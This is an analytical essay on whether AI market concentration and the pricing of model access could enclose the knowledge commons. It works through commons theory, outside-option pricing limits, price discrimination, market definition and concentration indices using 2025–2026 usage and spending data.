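# AI market concentration, the price of model access, and the knowledge commons

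## What the knowledge commons is and what enclosing it would mean

The knowledge commons is the knowledge that anyone may use and no single owner controls, together with the communities and institutions that maintain it. It includes Wikipedia, open-source software, free research papers, and public forums where strangers answer each other's questions. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have used much of this material to train large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write replies to requests. The companies sell access to these models. Some writers argue that a few of these companies will gain enough market power to charge everyone for knowledge that was once free. They call this enclosure, after the fencing of common land in England.

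Suppose a programmer writes a Python function that should start every call with an empty list, but the list still holds items from the previous call. On Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer each other's questions without pay, someone explained long ago that Python creates a default list like this one once, when it reads the function's definition, and then reuses it. The programmer can look for that page and read it for free, or she can paste her function into a language model and get the same explanation in seconds, along with a corrected version of her code.

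### Why knowledge is hard to fence

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if somebody can keep people from using it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018), a guide to the work that won Paul Romer that year's economics prize, gives a machine and a trained engineer as examples of rivalry, since while one factory is using either, another cannot. Ideas are non-rival. Ten million programmers can learn why the list keeps its old items without leaving less of the explanation for anyone else. Levine, a contributor to a later book on the subject, quotes Thomas Jefferson making the same point: whoever takes an idea from me "receives instruction himself without lessening mine".

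Excludability is a matter of degree, and it changes with law and technology. Nobody can keep people from using the Pythagorean theorem. A satellite television broadcast is just as non-rival, but its owner can encrypt it and sell the key. Patents and secrecy can also keep people from using inventions. The forum answer is almost as hard to restrict as the theorem, because its author gave up control by posting it. The same answer in a private chat with a model is still non-rival, but only the person in the chat and the company running the model see it.

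### Hess and Ostrom: knowledge as something people maintain

Charlotte Hess, a librarian, and Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who had spent decades on fisheries, forests and irrigation, brought the study of shared natural resources to bear on knowledge. For Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, a commons is a resource that a group shares and that is open to social dilemmas, situations in which what suits each person separately harms the group. They use a grid that crosses the two properties:

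| | One person's use leaves as much for others | One person's use leaves less for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude people** | Public goods: useful knowledge, sunsets | Common-pool resources: libraries, irrigation systems |
| **Easy to exclude people** | Toll or club goods: journal subscriptions, day-care centres | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers |

*Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) explains why knowledge and libraries fall into different categories. It separates the idea from the artifact that carries it and from the facility that stores the artifact. In the programming example, the idea is the explanation, the artifact is the web page, and the facility is the forum with its servers and moderators. Use can wear out the facility but not the idea. In April 2025, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia reported that automated crawlers accounted for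 65 percent of its most expensive traffic (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*).

The best-known argument about commons is the biologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968), in which herdsmen who share a pasture each add cattle until they ruin it. Hess and Ostrom answer that Hardin described a pasture with no rules. Many real groups manage shared resources well, with clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that start small. Hess and Ostrom leave open whether those lessons carry over from an irrigation ditch to something as large as the knowledge commons. The economist Rufus Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the analogy with older commons but insists that knowledge differs from them fundamentally. The disagreement seems to me smaller than the title suggests, since Hess and Ostrom say that most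 knowledge is not used up. They also draw attention to upkeep. People have to write answers and delete spam, and a reader who does neither still benefits.

Their 2003 article also divides ownership into five rights: to enter, to take things out, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell. Any reader of the forum has the first two, and experienced members share in managing it. The company that runs the site holds the right to exclude, so it could block access even to this public source. An open licence on the answers limits that power, because others may copy them and host them elsewhere.

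### Boyle's second enclosure movement

Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, English landowners turned common land into private property, and villagers lost their rights to graze animals or gather firewood there. Thomas More complained in the sixteenth century that sheep were devouring men, meaning that landlords were evicting farmers to raise sheep for wool. Defenders of enclosure reply that a single owner had reason to drain and improve the land, so it fed more people. Historians still dispute how much output rose.

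In *The Public Domain*, the legal scholar James Boyle (2008) argues that a second enclosure movement is under way, this time over "the intangible commons of the mind". His examples are patents on gene sequences and business methods, and a European directive that gives owners rights over compilations of facts. In each case the state creates or extends a property right over something people had thought nobody could own.

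*Fencing off ideas* (Boyle, 2002) also describes two ways in which knowledge differs from land. The first is that countless people can use a digital text at the same time, while two farmers cannot use one field for grazing and for crops. Overuse is therefore rarely a problem with knowledge. The usual worry is that nobody will pay to create what everyone can copy, which is the standard case for patents and copyright. Boyle answers that case with the second difference, which is that information is an input to more information. Stronger intellectual property rights may reward today's inventor while raising costs for the next one, so enclosure can slow the innovation it is supposed to encourage.

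The failure of the comparison with pasture matters for AI because copying alone does not enclose knowledge. Villagers could no longer use a pasture they had lost, but when a company copies the forum's answer about Python lists into its training data, the answer is still on the forum.

The astronomer Peter Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, concedes that AI companies add a new resource, the trained model, rather than seize an old one. He still calls the result theft, because shared wealth becomes private gain and because large numbers of poor machine-written contributions exhaust the volunteers who review them. The first complaint is about what contributors receive, not what users pay. A company that gave the forum's members nothing would leave them with a grievance even if it sold its answers at cost.

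### Three things "enclosure" could mean

**Closure** means that the public source itself is no longer open to everyone. The forum puts its pages behind a fee or a login, and the programmer can no longer read the answer about lists. AI companies need not do this themselves. Noroozian and colleagues describe website owners who are unhappy that their pages are being harvested, and who tell crawlers to stay out, tighten their terms of service or buy blocking software. These measures are crude and also restrict researchers and web archives. If good data then has to be bought, the companies best able to pay gain an advantage over newcomers.

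**A toll** means that the source stays open, but people must pay for the only practical way to reach it. The page about lists is still there, but the programmer can hardly find it among machine-written imitations, or her employer expects fixes too quickly for her to spend an hour searching. This meaning of enclosure depends most on a market-power argument, because competition among many sellers should keep the toll near the cost of providing the route.

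**Decay** means that people stop maintaining the source. Programmers ask a model instead, nobody posts the answers in public, and the forum goes out of date. The old page about lists stays correct for as long as Python works that way, but a software library released next year may never get a page. Decay could happen without a monopoly, even with a hundred competing providers or with models that cost nothing.

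A fall in human contributions does not necessarily mean the commons is shrinking, because AI can add to it as well as draw on it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises a model in which AI only recycles general knowledge, while human effort replenishes the stock at a fixed rate, λ. The paper argues that AI may raise λ by making it easier to turn a private insight into a public contribution, and it adds a second rate, γ, for what AI contributes directly. Its evidence that γ is above zero includes AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The net effect depends on whether these gains outweigh the lost human effort. For the forum, the question is whether useful answers still reach the public, from people or from AI.

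### How companies sell model access

Most individuals use a model through a subscription, paying a regular fee for an app with limits on use. Within those limits, additional questions cost nothing. Software developers more often use an API, which lets their own programs send requests to a model. They pay by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price of the model of that name as $8 per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and $40 per million tokens of output (the reply). The previous version cost $10 and $50, respectively. Customers can also buy Fable 5.2 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

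The charge for a request is simple to work out:

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

with prices per million tokens. (Text that the provider has already processed and stored has its own, lower rate.) Suppose the programmer's question and code come to 300 tokens and the reply to 700. At the Fable 5.2 prices she pays (300 × 8 + 700 × 40) / 1,000,000 dollars, or about three cents. OpenAI's rate card for businesses that pay by the token includes a small model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, which brings the same exchange to about four hundredths of a cent. Length matters too. If a model set to reason at greater length produces ten times as many output tokens, the Fable figure rises to roughly 28 cents.

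The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or, where the licence allows, sell access to it. Several companies can then offer the same model, and if one charges much more than the computing costs, another can profit by undercutting it. Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell access to a closed model.

Three terms help in judging these prices. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, which here is mainly the cost of computing more tokens. Computing is rival, unlike the knowledge in the model, because a chip busy with one request has less capacity for the next. Market power is the ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level. Rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource or a firm in its present use.

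A price above marginal cost does not by itself show rent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that the first version of an idea-based product is expensive and further copies are cheap, so a firm that charged only marginal cost would never recover its initial outlay. In an invented example, a provider sells a billion answers a year at three cents each, and the computing for each costs one cent. Its mark-up is two thirds of the price, and it collects $20 million a year above marginal cost. At that same mark-up, the provider earns no rent if training, staff and an ordinary return to investors come to $20 million a year, but it earns $15 million in rent if they come to $5 million.

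### The claims to be tested

The argument for a toll requires several claims to be true together. Three sellers may still charge low prices if customers can switch in an afternoon, and switching costs matter less if every seller's prices are low. Closure and decay of the commons need separate evidence, because either could occur in a competitive market.

1. **A dominant provider could charge a lot for public knowledge.** Evidence that the free route costs users little extra time or quality would count against this, since few will pay more for a model than it saves them.
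2. **A few companies dominate the market.** The claim weakens if sales are widely spread, or if leaders keep losing their place to entrants, once the market includes everything customers treat as a substitute.
3. **Economies of scale will keep the number of providers small.** Newcomers that match the leaders at a fraction of their spending would be evidence against it. So would average costs that stop falling while a firm is still small relative to the market.
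4. **Providers earn monopoly prices.** Prices that fall in step with costs tell against this, as does income that fails to cover training and other fixed costs as well as computing. Losses need care, though, because a firm may accept them now in the hope of raising prices later.
5. **Switching is too costly for most customers.** The contrary evidence would be customers who move their work quickly and cheaply, or who routinely use several providers at once.
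6. **Customers lack good alternatives to the leading closed models.** This fails if open-weight models, or other outside options, do most of the same work nearly as well at a price close to the cost of computing.
7. **Public sources are closing or decaying.** Sources that stay free to read, and new questions that keep getting sound public answers, would count against it. A drop in the number of posts is weaker evidence than it looks: if the missing posts are the five-hundredth request to explain Python's default lists, the commons has lost very little.

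## How much a dominant provider could charge for public knowledge

In *The Enclosure of the Mind*, Scott Timcke argues from Marxian political economy that a few companies will collect rent on knowledge the public produced. Employers have long depended on lawyers, engineers and analysts because nobody could separate the expertise from the people who had it. A model supplies some of that expertise, so an employer can rent it by the token instead of hiring. Only a few firms can pay for the chips, data centres and electricity behind the best models, and they sell access on their own terms. Today's low prices don't reassure Timcke, because the owners of railways, telecommunications networks and digital platforms also subsidised their services at first, then sought profit once customers depended on them.

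According to an essay on the Bot Populi website, AI companies also treat their datasets, model designs and training techniques as trade secrets, which makes it harder for public-interest researchers to develop alternatives. The essay describes artists who report losing commissions to image generators. If the people who produce knowledge lose their income this way, they will produce less of it, and the free alternatives to a model will get worse.

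In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) share Williams's complaint that common wealth becomes private gain, and apply it to Wikipedia. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon now pay the foundation that hosts Wikipedia for high-volume access. Khattar and Kostakis fear that a few such customers could gain influence over the encyclopedia by threatening to leave.

Some economists made a similar argument about earlier technology companies. Mazzucato (2019) wrote that digital platforms used public-sector technologies to reach a position where they extract "massive rents" from consumers and workers. In *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2024) argues that a young technology company wins users by serving them well, then starts to exploit them when growth slows and investors still expect rising profits.

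These writers' combined argument is that AI companies absorb public knowledge at little cost and sell it back cheaply while people abandon other ways of working. The free sources and old skills decline, and the few companies left then raise their prices. None of them works out how high the prices could go.

### The most a buyer will pay

A buyer's outside option is the best thing she could do instead of buying from a given provider. It sets a limit on what that provider can charge her:

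highest price = value with the model − value of her best alternative

Suppose a user values a finished task at $100. Doing it with free sources takes time she values at $60, which leaves her $40 better off. A model that did it instantly would leave her better off by $100 minus its price. If only one company sells such a model, it can charge her up to $60. At $61 she would be only $39 better off, so she would use the free sources instead.

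If an open-weight model leaves her $92 after she has paid for the computing and spent a few minutes correcting the result, the company with the closed model can charge no more than $8. If there is no open-weight model and the free sources decay until they leave her only $10, the company can charge up to $90.

| Situation | Free sources leave her | Open-weight model leaves her | Most the closed provider can charge |
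|---|---|---|---|
| Lone provider, healthy free sources | $40 | not available | $60 |
| Open-weight rival, healthy free sources | $40 | $92 | $8 |
| Lone provider, decayed free sources | $10 | not available | $90 |
| Open-weight rival, decayed free sources | $10 | $92 | $8 |

The last row assumes the open-weight model stays as good after the free sources decay. It might get worse, because its developers also train on public text, but the closed model could get worse for the same reason. If decay cut the value of the closed model's work from $100 to $80, a lone provider could charge $70 instead of $90.

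A provider can therefore charge a high price only if there is no good rival model and the free route is, or has become, slow or poor. For many questions, the free route is fast and good. A programmer who wonders why her Python list keeps its old items might find the answer on a forum in three minutes. If her time is worth $60 an hour, she will pay at most $3 to avoid the search. A lawyer who has to compare four hundred court judgments will pay far more, even if every judgment is free to read.

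### Why the price may stay well below the limit

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo answer the rent argument by saying that "willingness to pay is not the price". Suppose a second company sells an equally good closed model for $5. The buyer can keep $95 by switching, so the first company can charge no more than $5, and each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to cost. The two companies might tacitly keep prices high instead, but Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply that many customers would then move to less capable open-weight models. In the example, the two companies could not charge more than $8 even if they coordinated fully.

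*Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, explains that a credible alternative to a provider strengthens a buyer's bargaining position even if that alternative has no market share. It cites industry reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes open-weight models, has anchored the prices of AI access in China since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. The small market share of open-weight models would therefore be poor evidence that they fail to hold prices down.

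The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer how much people value a model from what they pay for it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. A programmer who knows both models and still pays $10 must value the difference at $9.50 or more. This is plausible if her time is worth $60 an hour, since the American model would only have to save her about ten minutes. But she may also be paying out of habit, or because her employer chose the model.

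Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, suggest but do not establish that sellers could charge much more. *State of AI* (2026) compares models on the service and reports that a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. It concludes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their pricing power for important work. But customers may use an expensive model heavily because it is better, so a comparison between models cannot show how many customers one company would lose by raising its own price. If the figures did describe a single company's customers, that company could raise its price by 10 percent, lose less than 1 percent of its sales, and profit from doing it again. It would hold back only if it wanted more customers now in order to charge them more later, which is what Timcke suspects.

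### When users end up worse off than before AI

A lone provider that charges $60 takes the whole gain from the technology and leaves the buyer with $40, the same as before the model existed. After the free sources decay, she pays $90 and keeps $10, which makes her $30 worse off than before AI. That $30 is the clearest case of paying for public knowledge, because it replaces help she used to get for free. The other $60 pays for the time the model saves her.

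Her outside option can also get worse while every page stays online. If her competitors use the model, her client may offer $50 for work that used to bring $100. Using free sources still takes $60 worth of her time, so she would turn the job down rather than rely on them. The provider can then charge her up to $50. That is less than before, but it would leave her with nothing, and the client has gained the other $50.

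Lost skills also make free sources less valuable to a customer. Timcke describes a corporation that replaces most of its analysts with a model and a few supervisors. To use those sources as it did before, it would have to hire and train people again.

These losses would give a company a reason to sell cheaply now and charge more later. But when a public forum goes out of date, every seller of models benefits, including those that did not lose money on low prices. A company that loses money on each answer can expect to recover it only if few rivals remain when it raises prices, and the forum's decline does not keep rivals out.

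Molly White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, warns that if contributors adopt paywalls and restrictive licences against AI companies, they could destroy the commons they are trying to protect. These restrictions would also leave readers with worse alternatives to AI, so AI companies could charge readers more.

### Separating knowledge from computing, engineering and convenience

Williams cites an estimate that the training text would be the most expensive part of a major model if companies had to pay for it, and infers that the text accounts for most of the model's value. Even if that is right, a company can't necessarily charge for that value, because its competitors may have the same text. Similarly, a restaurant needs water but can't charge extra for having it when the restaurant next door has it too.

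Public text is in much the same position. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that developers train mostly on text that any team willing to process it can get. A Lawfare article about copyright explains that when anyone may copy and distribute a book, its price falls to the cost of copying, which is close to zero for a digital file. So a company can charge for public knowledge only if it has something else that its rivals lack, or if the public copy is no longer available. Grogan also argues that training a large model gives no lasting advantage at all. The availability of free text isn't enough to show this, because a newcomer also needs chips and engineers. Grogan does accept that data from particular customers' use of a model may give its developer an advantage.

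Suppose the lone provider's $60 price consists of $2 for computing, $8 for a share of training, staff and an ordinary return to investors, and $50 of rent. The buyer is willing to pay $60 for the convenience, but it costs only $10 to supply. A rival with the same costs could push the price down to $10, which would still cover the computing, work and capital that went into the model, and the buyer would keep $90.

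Contributors could still object that they receive none of the $10. Khattar and Kostakis propose a "commons levy" on AI companies that use public sources heavily. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain with AI companies as a group. It is hard to bargain individually when a company can copy openly licensed work for free without an agreement.

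Who would bear such a charge depends on competition. Suppose the charge is $1 per task. Competing providers that sell at cost would raise their price from $10 to $11, passing the charge on to users. A lone provider already charging $60 could not raise its price without losing the buyer, so the dollar would come out of its rent. Users would therefore bear most of the levy if the market is competitive and the fear of monopoly is mistaken. They might still gain if the money maintained the free sources. In the example, keeping the value of those sources from falling from $40 to $10 saves a lone provider's customer $30.

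### Monopoly rent, temporary returns and scarce chips

Economists disagree about how much of a company's high profit counts as rent. O'Reilly separates "rising tide rents", which reward innovation and spread its benefits, from "robber baron rents", which come from power over others. *Mapping modern economic rents* similarly separates good rents, which are key to innovation and growth, from bad ones, which add to stagnation and inequality. O'Reilly gives the example of a patented drug. The patent lets its owner charge a high price for some years, until other manufacturers may copy the drug, and the size of the price drop then shows how much rent the owner was collecting.

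Looking only at successful companies exaggerates rent. Suppose four companies each spend $1 billion developing a model and only one succeeds. The winner has to earn $4 billion for the four together to break even. If it does, an observer who ignores the three failures will see $3 billion of excess profit, although investors as a group have earned nothing. But if the winner collects another $4 billion every year because nobody can challenge it, the risk it took no longer explains the income.

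A temporary lead may not make a company rich. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its revenue from the invention on staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed rescuing. They expect AI developers to face the same pressure, since a developer that stops spending on the next model will soon lose its lead.

They also argue that much of the rent goes to suppliers of scarce hardware, such as the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and memory makers. A user could then pay a high price to an AI company that keeps little of it. Building more chip factories would lower that price, but breaking up the AI company would not.

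*Critical approaches to rentiership* (Birch and Ward, 2023) describes critics who think that dividing rents into good and bad makes a false contrast between productive capitalists and parasitic ones. *Capitalism as Usual?* (Rikap, 2023) summarises the economist Cédric Durand's view that digital companies profit from rents and monopolies that politics makes possible, much as feudal lords took wealth from their subjects. The critics have a point, because one company can improve its model and make it hard for customers to leave in the same year. To judge the fear of enclosure, we only need to ask whether high profits last once rivals have had time to catch up. In 2024 O'Reilly thought that AI developers were still in the innovative stage.

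A provider can collect rent without raising its price. O'Reilly and his colleagues found that the sponsored products Amazon users clicked most were 17 percent more expensive than the best results and ranked 33 percent lower by Amazon's own measures. An AI company could likewise put advertisements in its answers. If the advertisements wasted $10 of the buyer's time, the most she would pay the lone provider would fall from $60 to $50, because her outside option limits the sum of the price and the value of her lost time.

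### Price discrimination and who gets excluded

So far the example has had one buyer. Real customers differ in what they will pay. A company practises price discrimination when it charges them different prices for reasons other than cost. Suppose a lone provider has three customers. A consultant will pay up to $60 for an answer, a teacher $20 and a student $3. Each answer costs the provider $1 to supply.

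If the provider must set one price, it charges $60, which excludes the teacher and the student but earns $59 from the consultant. At $20 it would serve two customers and earn $38, and at $3 it would serve all three and earn $6. If it could charge each customer her own maximum, it would serve all three and earn $80, but none of them would be better off than with her outside option.

Companies rarely know the most each customer would pay, but they can set prices closer to it. The Main Thread's newsletter article *LLM token economics is textbook monopoly behaviour* lists student discounts, regional prices and contracts with large businesses as examples. Negotiation reveals more about what a customer would pay. In experiments with AI negotiators, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the most successful sellers opened far above cost and made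 concessions over several rounds, so that buyers who resisted more paid less.

A provider can also offer several versions and let customers choose. Suppose it adds a slower version that is worth $25 to the consultant and $18 to the teacher, and also costs $1 to supply. The provider charges $18 for it, and the teacher buys it. The consultant would gain $7 by buying the slower version at that price, so the provider has to cut the price of the fast version to $53 to offer the same gain. Its total profit is $69, and the student is still excluded.

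The company could earn even more by removing a feature from the slow version that only the consultant needs. If the slow version were then worth $18 to her as well, the company could charge her the full $60 for the fast one. A company with market power therefore has a reason to limit its cheap product even when a better one would cost no more to provide.

Charging customers different prices does not prove that a provider has market power. OpenAI has offered half-price processing to customers who can wait up to 24 hours. The Main Thread calls this price discrimination, since impatient customers pay more. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* explains the discount as a way to manage congestion, because patient customers' work can run when chips would otherwise be idle. Both explanations may be right.

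Stanford researchers estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while the companies earned about $7 billion in American revenue. The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, thinks the estimate is five to ten times too high. Even then, users would have gained $10 billion to $19 billion, more than the companies' revenue. If these figures measure what users gained over their next-best alternative, a lone provider that knew the most each customer would pay could have captured the whole gain by charging that amount. If it had charged everyone the same price, it would have captured less and priced some customers out.

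How much the student loses by being priced out depends on why she will pay only $3. If she can find the answer on a free page in a few minutes, she loses little. But $3 may be all she has. If the free page then disappears, the answer becomes worth more to her, but she still can't pay more. At a single price of $60 she goes without the knowledge, while a company that charges customers different prices will sell it to her for her last $3.

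## Defining the market and measuring concentration

The lone provider in the earlier example can charge $60 because its buyer's only alternative is the free sources. To tell whether any real company is in that position, we first have to decide which products count as alternatives to its own. A company might sell most of the world's coding agents (programs that use a model to write and test software) and still be a small seller of AI as a whole.

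### Which products belong in the same market

Competition authorities define a market with the hypothetical-monopolist test. They take a group of products, such as all closed frontier models, and imagine that one company sold them all. Then they ask whether that company would profit from a small, lasting price rise, usually of 5 percent. If it would, the group is a market, because few customers see a good substitute outside it. If it would lose too many customers, the group leaves out a close substitute, so the authorities add that product and repeat the test.

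How many customers are too many depends on the mark-up. Suppose the monopolist is like the provider in an earlier example, which sold a billion answers a year at three cents each and paid one cent for the computing. A 5 percent rise takes the price to 3.15 cents, and the monopolist then earns 2.15 cents on each answer instead of 2. It comes out ahead if it still sells more than about 930 million answers, so it can afford to lose 7 percent of its sales. In general:

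largest loss it can afford = price rise / (price rise + mark-up)

with both as percentages of the original price. At a mark-up of 20 percent instead of 67, the monopolist could lose up to a fifth of its sales.

For API use as a whole, the test depends on whether businesses would run models on their own chips or go back to doing the work by hand, and for frontier models alone, on whether they would accept a weaker model. A programmer could replace a coding agent by pasting code into an ordinary chatbot, but this is so much slower that a 5 percent saving would rarely justify it. The test is harder to apply to consumer chatbots because many people use them for free, which leaves no price to raise by 5 percent. Authorities then have to consider a small drop in quality instead, such as more advertising or tighter limits on use.

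The best evidence on where the market for closed models ends comes from a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026). Lisk grouped 53 models by company and price tier and estimated how customers moved between the groups over the 27 weeks ending in February 2026. A 10 percent increase in one closed product's price raised use of another closed product by about 1.3 percent on average, and use of an open-weight product by less than 0.1 percent. The pattern was similar when an open-weight product's price rose. This suggests that closed and open-weight models were nearly separate markets. Lisk had to assume how much customers bought outside OpenRouter, but the difference in substitution hardly changed under other assumptions.

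A market definition that was right in February may have been too narrow by August. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway much like OpenRouter. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) argues that DeepSeek's cheap models never competed with Anthropic's expensive Opus models. But it also describes two Chinese open-weight models from the summer of 2026, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, as the first to take a meaningful share of the work that closed models used to do.

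The test can also mislead if today's price is too high or too low. In 1956 the US Supreme Court decided that du Pont, which made most of the cellophane sold in the country, competed with every other flexible wrapping. Critics replied that buyers were ready to switch to other wrappings because du Pont had already raised its price as far as it could. The opposite mistake is possible with AI. If companies are selling below cost to win customers, as Timcke suspects, a 5 percent price rise might drive almost nobody away, and the test would make the market look too small.

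### Calculating the index

Once we have a market, we can measure each company's share of its revenue, tokens or users. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of those shares, in percent. For five companies with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent:

40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which here is about 3.5. Because the index squares each company's share, the largest company contributes more than half of the 2,850 and the smallest contributes less than 1 percent. This makes the index useful for AI, where often only the leaders' shares are available, because the missing companies can change the total only slightly.

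In their 2010 guidelines, American competition authorities called a market highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500 and moderately concentrated if it was from 1,500 to 2,500 (*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, 2026). In 2023 they lowered the threshold for high concentration to 1,800. The example is highly concentrated by either standard.

The authorities use these thresholds to pick out mergers to examine more closely. A score above 1,800 does not show that anyone is overcharging. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers from worse ones.

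### New sellers and changing leaders in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines two sources of data on API use. The first is prices and daily token counts for hundreds of models, collected from OpenRouter's public pages and the Internet Archive. The second is Microsoft's records of how individual firms used models on its cloud service, Azure, between July 2023 and June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies building apps, while Azure's probably include more established businesses. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure in that period, so the comparison between model developers relies on the OpenRouter data. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and a third has a post at Amazon.

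During 2025 the number of model creators on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85. The number of inference providers, which run models and sell access to them, rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90. Both totals count every company that had ever appeared there, including those that have since left. Almost all the newcomers were on the open-weight side. By December, 75 of the 85 creators published open-weight models, and the number of creators of closed models had been ten since April. Anyone with enough chips can start selling access to an open-weight model, but has to train a new model to enter the closed side.

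Leading models rarely kept their position for long. The ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them had existed in February of that year. Some of this turnover came from companies replacing their own products. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and Google's main models lost little.

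The leading company changed as well. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50 percent early in 2025, Google overtook it with just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI led for a time after releasing a cheap coding model in August. A company that can lose its lead within months of a rival's release has good reason to be careful about raising prices. But overall concentration hardly changed. The leader, whichever company it was, held between 25 and 50 percent of tokens, and the runner-up held between 15 and 30 percent.

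Demirer and colleagues also calculated the index for separate kinds of work. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored nearly 8,000, but the figure for all work combined was much lower. For example, if one company did all the translation and another did all the programming, in equal amounts, each kind of work would score 10,000 but the two together would score 5,000. The combined figure is probably the better guide to market power here, because the leader in programming could start serving translators without building anything new. The exception would be a kind of work for which only one company's models were good enough.

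### Shares of spending, tokens and customers in 2026

The market looks most concentrated when measured by business spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on corporate use of AI, estimates that Anthropic received 55 percent of enterprise API spending, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Those shares put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, between 4,067 and 4,092, depending on how the remaining 5 percent is divided. A year earlier, Anthropic had 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, and the index was between 2,770 and 2,914. The increase is equivalent to going from about three and a half equal-sized companies to two and a half.

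Menlo Ventures' report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about the findings. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but Vercel's records of requests through its gateway support the same conclusion. With every request valued at the developer's list price, Anthropic took 65.1 percent of spending there in July 2026, which puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 4,200 before counting any other developer.

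The same gateway in the same month looks far less concentrated when measured in tokens. Anthropic had 29.8 percent, DeepSeek about a quarter, OpenAI 12.8 percent and Google 10.7 percent. These shares give an index of roughly 1,800 to 2,000, close to the US threshold for high concentration. The two results differ because Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times as much, on average, as everyone else's. Customers paid that premium even though the gateway lets them change models by editing one line of code.

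| What is measured | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| Enterprise API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,067 to 4,092 |
| Spending on Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | Anthropic 65% | above 4,200 |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | Anthropic 30%, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 13%, Google 11% | about 1,800 to 2,000 |

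Revenue is usually the better measure of market power, because a token from a small, cheap model and a token from a frontier model are hardly the same product. Token counts also give a lot of weight to agents, which repeatedly resend the same text to a model as they work. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the average agent's request in October at 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a person's. Revenue is also flawed as a measure, because a company's revenue share rises if it raises its price and loses only a few customers. Together, the two measures show that cheap rivals have taken a great deal of usage from the leaders but very little revenue.

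Akimitsu claims that models are the least concentrated part of the AI industry. Akimitsu gives a concentration index of about 1,150 for model use, based on OpenRouter data, compared with 1,410 for cloud computing, 4,174 for the fast memory that AI chips need, and 10,000 for the machines, made by only one company, that print the most advanced chips. The chip figures fit Garicano and Saa-Requejo's view that hardware suppliers collect much of the rent. But Menlo Ventures' spending shares would put models nearly level with memory and well above cloud computing.

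Routing marketplaces are an unrepresentative sample. A large company that has settled on one model can buy it directly from the developer or through its usual cloud service. Customers who want to compare prices and change models often have more reason to use a router, so the market looks more open there than it is elsewhere. Open-weight models handled 73 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of November 9, 2026. Vercel's figure for July was 36 percent, and Menlo Ventures' estimate for American businesses was 19 percent. Open-weight use was growing quickly, so the different months explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even on OpenRouter, closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending.

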